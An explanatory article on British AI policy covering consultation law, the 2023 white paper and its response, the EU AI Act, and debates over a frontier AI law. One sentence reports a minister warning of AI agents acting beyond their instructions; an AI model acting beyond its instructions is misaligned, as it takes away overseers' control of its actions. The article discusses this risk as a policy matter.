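# Government consultations on AI regulation, and whether to pass a frontier AI law or rely on existing regulators

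## How a government consults and what it can decide

A government consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) is a formal request for views on rules that ministers are thinking of making. The government publishes its proposals, and companies, regulators, researchers and members of the public send in comments by a closing date. Ministers later publish a reply saying what they will do. Their main choice is whether to pass a new AI law, and how broad to make it, or to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection.

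Ministers in the United Kingdom have changed their minds more than once about whether to pass a frontier AI law or rely on existing regulators. They chose existing regulators in a 2023 white paper, then promised a law for the most powerful AI models in 2024. They postponed it, and by December 2026 there was still no such law. Much of this history is hard to understand without knowing which announcements commit a British government to anything, and very few do.

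### From an open question to an Act of Parliament

The loosest exercise is the call for evidence, which a department uses to gather information before it has settled any proposals. A consultation comes later, once there is a draft policy to comment on. The University of Bath's *Responding to government consultations*, a guide for researchers, makes the same distinction. In a recent example, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on 8 December 2026, after ministers had proposed to bring more AI chatbots under online safety law. The public had seven weeks to comment (DCMS, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

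A white paper sets out policy the government intends to pursue, often with consultation questions at the back. The *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the handbook for officials who work on bills, describes a normal sequence of a green paper (a discussion document), a white paper and at least one round of public consultation, all before work on a bill begins. This sequence is a custom, so ministers can skip steps, and they can also drop a policy after setting it out in a white paper.

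A consultation ends with a government response, which summarises the replies and states what the government will do. Under the *Consultation Principles 2018*, a Cabinet Office code, departments should publish the response within twelve weeks or explain the delay, and should state how many replies they received. Neither the code nor the response has legal force. If the response announces a law, the department still has to secure time in Parliament for the bill.

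A department that wants to introduce a bill must bid for a slot in the programme for the next session of Parliament, which usually lasts about a year. Many proposals stop at this stage, because the Cabinet committee that considers bids, the Parliamentary Business and Legislation (PBL) Committee, usually receives about twice as many as there are slots. According to the government's public guidance, *Legislative process*, the committee considers the government's political priorities, how far officials have got with the proposals, and whether ministers could reach a similar result through secondary legislation or without legislation. An AI bill starts at some disadvantage on the last point, because existing regulators already have powers over many uses of AI.

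Under the *Guide to Making Legislation*, ministers should not promise a bill for the coming session until the committee has agreed to include it. Before then, they may say only that they intend to legislate "when parliamentary time allows", and only if their colleagues have agreed to the policy. The phrase usually means that the policy has been approved but the bill has no slot in the legislative programme.

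The bills that win slots appear in the King's Speech, which opens the session. Cabinet settles the list about a month beforehand. Listing a bill is the strongest public signal a government gives short of introducing it, but the PBL Committee must still clear the final text before introduction and can postpone the bill to a later session or remove it. The government can also use the speech to state an aim without listing a bill, and an aim occupies no slot. The government's specialist drafters, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, usually start work only after a bill has both a slot and ministers' agreement on its content, so a department can spend a year promising a law that has no official draft.

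Once a minister introduces the bill, each House of Parliament takes it through the same stages:

- first reading, a formality at which a clerk reads out the title;
- second reading, a debate and vote on the main principles;
- committee stage, where members go through the text line by line and can amend it;
- report stage, a further round of amendments in the chamber;
- third reading, the last debate before the bill moves on.

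The two Houses then exchange amendments until they agree on one text, and the bill becomes an Act when it receives Royal Assent. An emergency bill can pass in days, while a large one may take the whole session. Amendments must relate closely to the subject of the bill, so ministers who lack an AI bill can add AI provisions to another bill only if it covers a related subject.

Even an Act may change nothing at first. Many provisions start on a date the government chooses, and ministers often have to fill in the details through secondary legislation, the regulations they make under powers in the Act. Parliament could write the main duties into an AI Act and let ministers update the technical definitions as models improve, but members would then vote without knowing exactly whom the Act will cover. Departments have to publish a memorandum justifying each power to make regulations, and powers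 to rewrite Acts by regulation get particular attention.

Before Royal Assent, completing one step does not oblige the government to take the next. Ministers who abandon a promised bill may suffer politically in Parliament or at an election, but no court will order them to introduce it. After Royal Assent, the Act is binding once its provisions are in force, and repealing it takes another Act. But ministers can leave a power to make regulations unused unless the Act also requires them to use it.

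### What the law requires of a consultation

Courts scrutinise how a government consults more than what it does afterwards. English common law contains no general duty to consult. Monckton Chambers' *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations* (2023) explains that a duty arises if a statute imposes it, a promise or consistent past practice has given people a legitimate expectation of consultation, or failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair.

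Where the duty exists, four requirements apply. They come from a 1985 case against Brent council in London, *ex parte Gunning*, and lawyers call them the Gunning principles:

1. The proposals must still be at a formative stage.
2. The government must give enough information, including its reasons, for people to think about the proposals intelligently and reply.
3. People must have adequate time to do so.
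4. The government must conscientiously take the replies into account before it finalises its decision.

The Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014 in a dispute about council tax. Central government had reduced its funding for council tax relief, and the London borough of Haringey proposed to pass the shortfall on to claimants. It asked residents how to share out the cut but did not mention that it could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or draw on its reserves. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), only about 20 of 1,287 responses mentioned other ways to find the money. The justices declared the consultation unlawful because fairness required at least a brief account of the alternatives and of the council's reasons for rejecting them. They did not order a new consultation because they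 thought it would be disproportionate by then.

A department that asked only how existing regulators should handle AI, and gave no reason for ruling out a new law, might face the same objection. It is less clear than it once was whether a court would uphold it. Haringey had a statutory duty to consult, but no statute obliges ministers to consult before they settle AI policy in general, so a white paper consultation on AI is normally voluntary. The older view, summarised in guidance from the law firm Pinsent Masons, was that voluntary consultations must also follow the Gunning principles. *The evolving consultation "duty"* (Robertson, Gregory and Edwards, January 2025) reports that judges have cast doubt on this.

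In May 2025 the Court of Appeal narrowed the law further in a case between the National Council for Civil Liberties and the Home Secretary, which Laird (2025) lists among the quarter's notable rulings in *Public Law Case Update Q2 2025*. The court rejected the argument that an authority necessarily begins a formal consultation whenever it chooses to ask an interested party about a fairly definite proposal. The Administrative Court Blog's *Seeking views on "sufficiently crystallised" proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025) treats the ruling as significant for authorities that want to seek views informally without taking on the duties of a formal consultation. For AI policy, this probably means that ministers can talk privately to a few developers about a planned rule without having to consult everyone else. It would be much harder for them to present a published paper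 with questions and a closing date as an informal request for views.

All four principles concern procedure. Conscientious consideration means that officials read the replies and ministers weigh them with an open mind. After that, ministers may side with a small minority of respondents, or with none of them. A claimant who wins in court may get a declaration or a fresh consultation, but the government can then lawfully make the same decision again. The principles have limited force in Parliament. The Consultation Institute, which advises on public engagement, points out that Parliament is not under the same requirements as other public bodies, although courts often apply the common law to consultations that ministers run.

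Because the law on fair consultation requires the government to consult while a proposal is still at a formative stage, a minister who promises a specific law and then consults on it must remain willing to change it. This leaves the minister room to retreat, and people outside government will often find it hard to tell whether good arguments or pressure led to the change.

Ministers have meanwhile begun to consult less. In March 2026, *Ministers rip up consultation culture* announced a higher bar for writing new consultation duties into legislation. HM Treasury's letter to all ministers, *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), followed on 7 September. *Can Ministers deliver their 'Simplification and Agency' agenda?* (2026), on the blog Consultation Guru, quotes the letter's complaint that consultation had become "an industry of dither and delay", and doubts that judges will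 accept its plan to curb legitimate expectation. The letter also proposes to repeal most statutory duties to consult within this Parliament. *Do we REALLY want a 'Minister for Not Listening'?* (2026), on the same blog, observes that this is a much larger job. On 10 September, the Cabinet Office's *'Box-ticking' consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* (2026) announced a direction to every Secretary of State to end unnecessary consultations. *UK govt promises to reduce consultations in drive to speed up decisions* (2026), from the news service MLex, noted that this could affect the government's frequent calls for evidence on AI and other technology.

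### Four options, from guidance to a general law

After a consultation, ministers can choose from a series of options, each placing legal duties on more people than the last, or on people closer to the technology.

| Option | Who gains new legal duties | What ministers need from Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from existing regulators | Nobody | Nothing |
| Guidance, plus a statutory duty on regulators | The regulators | A short Act |
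| Frontier AI law | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | An Act, probably with regulations under it |
| Comprehensive AI law | Developers, suppliers and users of AI in many sectors | A large Act and many regulations |

The most limited option is for a regulator to publish guidance on how the law it already enforces applies to AI. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans, for example, still has to obey financial, equality and data protection law, and the guidance sets out what that involves. Ministers can start this quickly and revise it whenever they want, but the regulator gains no new powers.

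A statutory duty would typically require regulators to "have regard to", or consider, a set of principles for AI, such as safety and fairness. A regulator that ignored the principles could face a challenge in court, but two regulators could consider the same principle and reach different conclusions. The duty would not impose new obligations on AI companies or give regulators the staff or powers they lack.

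A frontier AI law puts duties on the companies that build the most capable models and leaves everyone else under existing law. A comprehensive AI law, such as the European Union's AI Act, covers AI in all sectors in one statute. These options can overlap, since a country with a frontier AI law would still want its medicines regulator to check AI in medical devices.

### Why frontier AI fits badly into a system of sectors

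Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year can be ordinary the next, so a law needs a test for which models it covers. One option is a compute threshold, which covers a model if its developer used more than a set number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) to train it.

British policy has mostly favoured regulation at the point of use, which applies rules to what an AI system does in a particular setting rather than to how its developer built the underlying model. This approach has merit because the same model may be harmless when it drafts letters and dangerous when it suggests drug doses, and a medicines regulator understands doses. It works well for a narrow product such as software that reads X-rays, where one regulator oversees the product, its maker and the likely harm.

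A general-purpose model doesn't fit that arrangement, because one company trains it, often abroad, and many other firms build services on it. A hospital, a bank and a recruitment agency may all inherit the same flaw. Three regulators will then each see part of the problem, while the developer who could fix it may answer to none of them. Regulators that cover the whole economy have some authority over developers. For instance, data protection law applies to personal data used in training, but it doesn't cover whether a model can break into computer networks.

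Some of the dangers do not belong to any sector. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), warned of serious incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, act beyond their instructions. Such an incident could happen inside the developer's company before any customer has used the model, when there is no point of use to regulate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) treats the development of frontier models as the gap in the British system and proposes a flexible regulator, working from broad principles, to fill it. This gap explains why the British debate since 2023 has centred on the third rung of the ladder, though it does not settle the argument for a law, since a government might try to cover it with voluntary testing or with more expert regulators.

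As of December 2026, the United Kingdom still takes the lightest approach, relying on existing regulators, with some additions. The business secretary describes this system in EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), and he rejected a frontier AI law in the same round of interviews (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical specialists and no regulatory powers, tests leading models before release with their developers' agreement. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Secondary legislation and another consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

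## The choice of existing regulators over an AI law, 2018 to March 2023

The British preference for existing regulators goes back to an inquiry by the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee, which reported in April 2018, five years before the white paper. The committee's report, *AI in the UK*, records that witnesses disagreed about whether AI needed its own law. The law firm Kemp Little warned that legislation could be almost out of date by the time Parliament enacted it. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, expected some suppliers to drop the AI label if only software carrying it was regulated. On the other side, the law firm Bristows argued that robust rules make people readier to trust a risky technology, as they have with flying. ORBIT, a research observatory, wanted a new AI regulator with powers to enforce standards.

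The peers sided with the sceptics. They remarked that few witnesses had said clearly what specific regulation they wanted. They concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and thought existing sector regulators were best placed to judge how any later rules would affect their sectors. They also asked the government's Office for AI to look for gaps in existing law. They warned that the extra work for regulators might be substantial, and wanted the National Audit Office to advise on whether regulators had enough money for it, especially the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

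Ministers accepted the conclusion the same year. It was a provisional judgement about the technology of 2018, but several later governments used it as the starting point for their policy.

### Reasons and doubts in 2021 and 2022

In September 2021 the UK government asked whether the approach was still right, and its *National AI Strategy* gave four reasons for keeping it. First, most harms from AI are extensions of older problems, such as discrimination, so it is hard to define the scope of an AI law. Second, the uses of AI vary so much that someone would have to settle the details case by case under any system. Third, regulators had already begun to respond, and empowering them was quicker than agreeing on one regime for every sector. Fourth, AI is entangled with other changes, such as the power of large online platforms, and a regulator that looks at a whole use can deal with them together.

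The strategy also listed four drawbacks:

- Regulators might make inconsistent or contradictory demands, which would put firms off using AI across several sectors.
- Regulators' mandates overlap, which creates uncertainty about who is responsible and lets some issues fall between them.
- Regulation might come to revolve around existing general laws, such as data protection, although the risks of AI are much broader.
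- International bodies were writing AI standards that apply across sectors, and these could overtake a national attempt at consistency.

Of the four reasons, only speed counts clearly against a general law. The variety of uses is a reason not to put all the detail in one statute, but Parliament could set broad principles and leave the detail to regulators. One of the ministers' three options was similar. The options were to remove some existing burdens, keep the sector-based approach, or add cross-sector principles or rules specific to AI. Ministers promised to choose in a white paper in early 2022.

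The white paper came more than a year late. In July 2022 ministers instead published a shorter policy paper, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), and invited evidence on it for ten weeks (UK Government, 2022). By then officials saw more problems with the existing arrangements. The paper described laws whose application to AI was often a matter of interpretation, regulators with overlapping remits, and risks that nobody adequately addressed. Regulators' powers also differed. The ICO could fine companies for breaking data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not issue fines for breaches of equality law. The department accepted that some regulators might need new powers but saw no need to give them all equal powers.

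The department proposed six principles for all regulators, without putting them into law. It asked regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures first, and to concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" rather than hypothetical ones. This is sensible advice for a regulator dealing with credit scoring, where there are complaints and data to examine, but it is less helpful for dangers that have not yet happened, which later became the main argument for a frontier AI law.

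The same paper described AI systems by two characteristics. They are adaptive, meaning that they learn patterns from data which people may be unable to explain, and autonomous, meaning that they can make decisions without a person's continuing control. Each regulator could then write a more detailed definition for its own field. The paper rejected the EU's plan for a fixed legal definition of AI and a central list of risks, because both could become outdated quickly and treat different uses alike. Officials also decided against leaving the definition entirely to regulators, since firms would then have no consistent idea of what the rules covered.

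### The white paper of March 2023

The white paper appeared on 29 March 2023, from a department that was less than two months old. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) kept most of the 2022 plan. It merged two of the six principles, on safety and on security, which left five:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep checking for risks.
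- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should know when and why an organisation uses AI, and be able to understand its decisions to a degree that suits the risk.
- **Fairness:** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its development and use.
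- **Contestability and redress:** people should, where appropriate, be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Regulators were to interpret the principles within their existing remits, mostly by issuing guidance, and to do so jointly where several of them covered the same use. The approach was to regulate particular uses of AI, so the department did not assign a risk level to any whole sector or technology. It argued that even in critical infrastructure some uses, such as spotting scratches on machinery, carry little risk.

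The principles had no legal force at first. Ministers feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation, and they cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, which warned against rushing to regulate. Industry strongly supported the voluntary start. Some regulators worried that they had no statutory basis for considering the principles, and some businesses also wanted the government to go further. The limits of the voluntary start were clearest for the principle of redress, since the department stated that the approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage.

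The department responded to these worries by proposing a statutory duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. A regulator that had considered a principle could still decide that its sector needed no action. The department expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", but would drop it if monitoring showed that the voluntary system was working. Ministers could therefore abandon the duty without contradicting the white paper.

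The government planned to coordinate regulators through a set of central functions, which it would at first carry out itself. Officials would monitor how well the system worked, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, and help regulators interpret the principles consistently. They would also inform businesses and the public, track foreign rules, and support a sandbox, a scheme in which firms develop new products with regulators' help. The Financial Conduct Authority's existing sandbox offered some evidence for the idea, having worked with more than 800 businesses and brought their products to market an estimated 40% faster.

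The department also relied mainly on the central team to deal with gaps in regulation. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, officials would identify it and suggest a response, such as widening one regulator's remit. They could not close the gap themselves, because a regulator's remit is normally set by statute. The white paper gave the example of self-driving cars. British road safety law worked by licensing human drivers, so no regulator could have fixed the problem through guidance, and Parliament eventually passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

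Foundation models, the general-purpose models that other firms adapt for their own products, were the hardest case. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the white paper. The department conceded that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but it judged specific regulation "premature" because researchers had not agreed on how the models worked, what they could do or what risks they posed. Officials also thought that heavy liability for developers would hamper innovation, because a developer can't foresee everything that other firms will do with a model. They considered it too soon to decide who in the supply chain should be liable.

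The first of these reasons was fair in March 2023, but disagreement about risks is also a reason to collect information, and the department partly accepted this. It suggested statutory reporting for models above a compute threshold and asked respondents for their views on measuring compute. For the time being, it promised only to monitor these models closely.

### The alternative in Brussels

The European Commission had proposed a comprehensive AI law in April 2021, five months before the British strategy. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. The Act is modelled on product safety law, in which a manufacturer must show that a product meets the rules before selling it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) explains that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU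 market. A British developer with customers in France therefore has to comply.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk.

| Category | Examples | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use such systems | February 2025, with two further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, stand-alone | Recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | Duties on makers before and after sale, and on users | 2 December 2027 |
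| High-risk, part of a regulated product | AI in medical devices | Similar duties, combined with product safety checks | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be told that they are dealing with AI, or that content is artificial | Mostly 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties in this category | – |

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. The maker of such a system must run a risk management process, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system must also meet standards of accuracy and security. Before selling it, the maker must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. Organisations that use the system have lighter duties, such as following the instructions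 and assigning competent people to oversee it.

Each member state appoints authorities to enforce these rules. They can demand documents, order a company to correct a system, and take the system off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7% for banned uses. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two figures. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises separate duties on general-purpose models. Much of the enforcement falls to bodies that existed before the Act. For instance, the existing financial supervisor is the default enforcer for AI in banking.

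The high-risk duties have not yet begun. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, subject to final deadlines, but the EU's legislators chose fixed dates. The member states' ministers approved the text on 29 June 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

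The amendments delayed the duties on stand-alone systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The omnibus also made some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role and companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The National Law Review (2026) cautions businesses against treating the changes as a general pause. Still, if the new date holds, the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after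 the Commission's proposal.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

The white paper used an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, to show how its principles would apply to software that reads application forms and ranks the candidates. An employer might use such software to pick the top twenty for interview. If the software was trained on the employer's past hiring decisions, and the employer rarely hired women for technical jobs, it may learn to rank women lower.

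In Britain the company can sell the tool without permission, and no AI law requires it to test the software for bias first. The earliest legal check usually falls on the employer. Under data protection law, the employer should assess the risks to applicants before processing their data in any way likely to put their rights at high risk, which will often include ranking them by software. It must also handle their data fairly and tell them how it uses the data. The ICO enforces these rules and can impose large fines.

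Data protection law has further safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In 2023 it allowed such decisions only in limited circumstances. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule, and most such decisions are now lawful if the applicant can learn about the decision, contest it and have a person review it. These safeguards do not apply if a recruiter seriously reviews the ranking before rejecting anyone.

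Equality law matters most after an applicant is rejected. Under the Equality Act 2010, a woman rejected by software that ranks job applicants can claim at an employment tribunal that the ranking put women at a particular disadvantage. The employer then has to justify the practice as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Her claim is normally against the employer or a recruitment agency, and the software company may never appear in the case. To bring the claim, she needs to suspect that software rejected her and find out how it treated other women, which one applicant can rarely do. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate a pattern of discrimination but cannot issue fines.

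Under the white paper, the department expected the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the ICO to work on new guidance with the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which oversaw recruitment agencies. The guidance could explain what information firms should provide, how to check a supplier, how to look for bias and how applicants could complain. Careful companies would have found this useful, but the law would have stayed the same for careless ones, since the guidance was to be voluntary and the regulators were only "supported and encouraged" to write it.

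Under the EU's Act, software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk. The Act has an exception for systems that perform only minor tasks, but it is not open to a system that profiles people, as this one does. From 2 December 2027, the company will have to do the following before it sells the tool:

1. Identify the risks, including discrimination, and reduce them.
2. Examine the training data for bias and correct what it finds.
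3. Write the technical documentation and instructions, and build in logging and human oversight.
4. Complete the conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the tool complies, and attach the CE mark used on other regulated products.
5. Register the tool in a public EU database.

The employer will have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and a rejected candidate will often be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. National authorities can inspect the documentation without waiting for a complaint.

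This is an improvement for the applicant because someone has to look for the bias before she applies. The protection is limited, though. The company does the conformity assessment for recruitment tools itself, with no outside examiner, so much depends on how often the authorities inspect. Most of the duties also don't apply to a tool already on the market when they begin, unless its maker changes the design significantly. In December 2026, an applicant in Paris still has to rely mainly on data protection and equality law, much like an applicant in London.

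### Arguments for and against a comprehensive law

Defenders of the British approach usually argue first that no new AI agency could match the expertise of existing regulators in every field. In a Lords debate in June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Markham said it was impossible for one regulator to act across business, health, education, defence and the media. However, many regulators know their sector but little about AI. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found gaps in technical expertise at many of them and asked whether a shared team of specialists would help. A comprehensive law also does not require a single regulator, as the EU's use of its financial supervisors shows. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute said in evidence to the UK Parliament that he read the white paper as a choice between existing regulators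 and a new body, since some existing regulators already work across all sectors.

The British side has the stronger argument on speed so far. A regulator can publish guidance within months, while the EU has needed years to legislate and then had to postpone its law's main duties. Lord Harper, another Conservative, warned that British legislation can be slow too, citing the seven years taken by the Online Safety Act. But guidance is quick only where the regulator already has adequate powers, and people who have been harmed may wait a long time for enforcement. Harper favoured a short statute requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, much like the duty his party's government proposed in 2023.

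The main weakness of relying on existing regulators is that they can leave gaps. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, pointed out that the government had not explained how its principles would apply in many sectors, including those with no specific regulator. Recruitment comes close to being one of these, because several bodies cover parts of it but none is responsible for the whole. The institute also warned that redress could be costly and unrealistic for many people even where the law protects them, and suggested an AI ombudsman. The government replied in 2023 that it could identify gaps centrally and that Parliament could fill them with targeted laws. This is true in principle, but each law would have to compete with other bills for scarce parliamentary time. A comprehensive law can leave gaps too. The high-risk duties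 in the EU's AI Act apply only to the uses and products it lists, so a harmful use outside the list may go uncovered until the list is amended.

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, argued for consistency in the June debate. Lawyers who use AI face the same questions about confidentiality, bias, transparency and training as other professions. He wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary, and preferably one regulator. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered that consistency is not always the most important aim. An energy regulator, for example, has to consider decarbonisation as well as consumers. Her point justifies different rules for different risks, but it does little to help a company that receives conflicting instructions from two regulators about the same product, a problem businesses had raised with the government before the white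 paper.

The argument about cost depends on the type of firm. Lord Young of Acton, also a Conservative, told the House that more red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments over small newcomers. The white paper also raised concerns about small firms, but it warned that incoherence in the existing patchwork of regulation could drive a disproportionate number of them out of the market. A lighter British regime saves exporters less than it appears to. Cooley's *UK's new pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) noted that many companies would have to comply with EU rules anyway. A firm that sells only in Britain avoids the cost of the EU's assessments and paperwork, but its customers go without the protection those rules provide.

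Legal certainty probably comes from settled guidance and a few years of enforcement, and neither Britain nor the EU had much of either by the end of 2026. Britain's 2022 policy paper described a start-up that held back from legal and financial services because it could not tell what compliance would involve. The paper also cited Facebook's owner, Meta, which gave unclear rules as a reason for shutting down its facial recognition system in 2021. Companies in the EU have also faced uncertainty, despite its detailed statute. They prepared for a deadline that was changed in the final week, and according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft that summer.

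The arguments against a comprehensive law apply much more strongly to the EU's version, with its long lists and detailed duties before sale, than to a short statute that would give existing regulators common principles and make somebody responsible for the gaps.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who had sat on the 2018 committee, made the best-known British attempt at such a statute. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords in November 2023. It was a private member's bill, which a backbencher proposes without the government's support, and such bills rarely become law. Holmes's bill passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it again failed to become law.

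The bill would have required ministers to create an AI Authority. The Authority would have checked that regulators took account of AI and aligned their approaches, looked for gaps between them, and reviewed whether existing laws were adequate. It would also have accredited independent AI auditors. Clause 2 set out regulatory principles to which the Authority "must have regard", and clause 6 provided for public engagement (Holmes, 2025, *AI Regulation Report*). Businesses that develop or use AI would have had to appoint an AI officer responsible for its safe and unbiased use.

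Much of this came from the white paper. The bill's principles included the same five, and many of the Authority's tasks matched the central functions planned for officials inside government. Holmes wanted to give these principles and functions a legal basis and make an independent body responsible for them, which the white paper had mentioned as a longer-term possibility. He left the sector regulators in place, so the usual objection to a single AI regulator mostly doesn't apply to his proposal. A better objection is that the bill left much to later regulations and did not specify what the Authority could do if a regulator refused to follow its lead.

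By June 2026 Holmes was arguing that the voluntary approach had failed. One of his examples was young people who miss out on job interviews without knowing that AI rejected them. At the end of that month's debate he asked the minister what happens in fields with no competent regulator, and how the government would ensure consistency across the others. Lloyd addressed consistency but not the fields without a regulator.

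## The white paper consultation and its result, March 2023 to February 2024

The consultation opened on 29 March 2023, the day the white paper appeared, and ran for twelve weeks, to 21 June. The UK Government's *AI regulation* (2023) lists the seven subjects on which ministers wanted views: the principles, the statutory duty on regulators, the central functions, education and awareness, legal responsibility for AI, foundation models, and a sandbox. Ministers asked 33 questions, 12 with fixed answers and 21 with free-text answers. None asked directly whether Parliament should place duties on the developers of the most powerful models, so people who wanted such a law had to raise it under an open question, such as the one about other ways of governing foundation models.

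The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology received 409 written responses, 232 through an online survey and 177 by email. Officials removed 50 duplicates and blanks, which left 359.

| Type of respondent | Responses |
|---|---|
| Industry, large businesses, trade unions and trade associations | 132 |
| Individuals | 63 |
| Universities, research organisations and think tanks | 39 |
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 37 |
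| Charities and campaign groups | 28 |
| Other | 24 |
| Regulators | 23 |
| Legal and professional advisory bodies | 13 |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the first group as the majority, but it made up only 37% of the total, or 47% with the smaller businesses included. The group also combines trade unions with employers, who often want different things from AI regulation.

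Officials also spoke to 364 people during the consultation, 278 of whom attended one of 19 roundtables. The department held some of these roundtables for groups it seldom hears from, including small firms, open-source developers and members of marginalised communities. The other participants took part in external events, one-to-one meetings or talks with regulators.

Officials left 84 of the 359 written responses out of their counts; these were emails that did not follow the consultation questions. The proportions in the government response therefore rest on at most 275 responses, and on fewer for questions that some people skipped. The proportions are approximate, and the department published a key in which "some" means between a tenth and a fifth of those who answered and "a small number" means fewer than ten. For most questions, it did not say how the answers differed between companies,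 charities and regulators. Several creative organisations sent identical or nearly identical responses about copyright, and officials counted each one. The department accepted that the sample might not represent public opinion. The figures give a fair idea of which arguments were common among people with a stake in the policy, but they are a poor measure of how much support it had in the country.

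A separate set of questions on the economic analysis drew 64 responses. More than half disagreed that the government's case for acting covered all current and future harms of AI. Officials had estimated that adjusting to the new framework would cost businesses between £107 million and £6.7 billion, which is too wide a range to judge whether the plan was worth the cost.

### What respondents said and what ministers decided

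Ministers replied on 6 February 2024, almost 33 weeks after the consultation closed. Under the Cabinet Office's code, the government should respond within twelve weeks, and ministers had promised in the white paper to respond in autumn 2023, as Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's response to 2023 White Paper on AI regulation* (2024) points out.

| Subject | What respondents said | What the government decided |
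|---|---|---|
| Five principles | Over half agreed they would cover the risks if implemented effectively | Kept them unchanged and issued guidance to regulators |
| Existing routes to redress | Over half thought them inadequate | Created no new route; continued to study liability |
| Statutory duty on regulators | Over half agreed it would strengthen regulators' mandates | No duty for now; kept the idea under review |
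| Central functions | Nearly all agreed | Began to set them up inside the department |
| Shared team of AI experts | Over three quarters agreed | Dropped it in favour of a fund for regulators |
| Legal responsibility through existing law | Most disagreed that it would be fair and effective, or were neutral | No change to the law; further work on developers of the most capable models |
| Foundation models | Many thought they might need their own approach | Accepted that binding rules would eventually be needed |
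| Sandbox | A large majority were in favour | Funded a pilot advice service run by four regulators |

The department asked whether the principles would cover the risks of AI "when implemented effectively", so a respondent could say yes while doubting that anyone would implement them. Most of those who disagreed had that doubt, citing weak enforcement, the lack of statutory backing, and regulators without enough staff or skills. Many respondents wanted the principles to mention human rights. The department declined, saying that regulators are already bound by human rights law. This is correct, but the law applies much less directly to the private companies that build most of the systems.

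One of the clearest complaints was about redress. Respondents said that people often cannot tell when AI has harmed them, and that those who can tell often cannot afford to sue. Participants in the roundtables on public trust strongly supported an AI ombudsman, which the Ada Lovelace Institute had also supported, and some written responses asked for something similar. The department answered that regulators were already clarifying the existing routes to redress, and did not take up the proposal.

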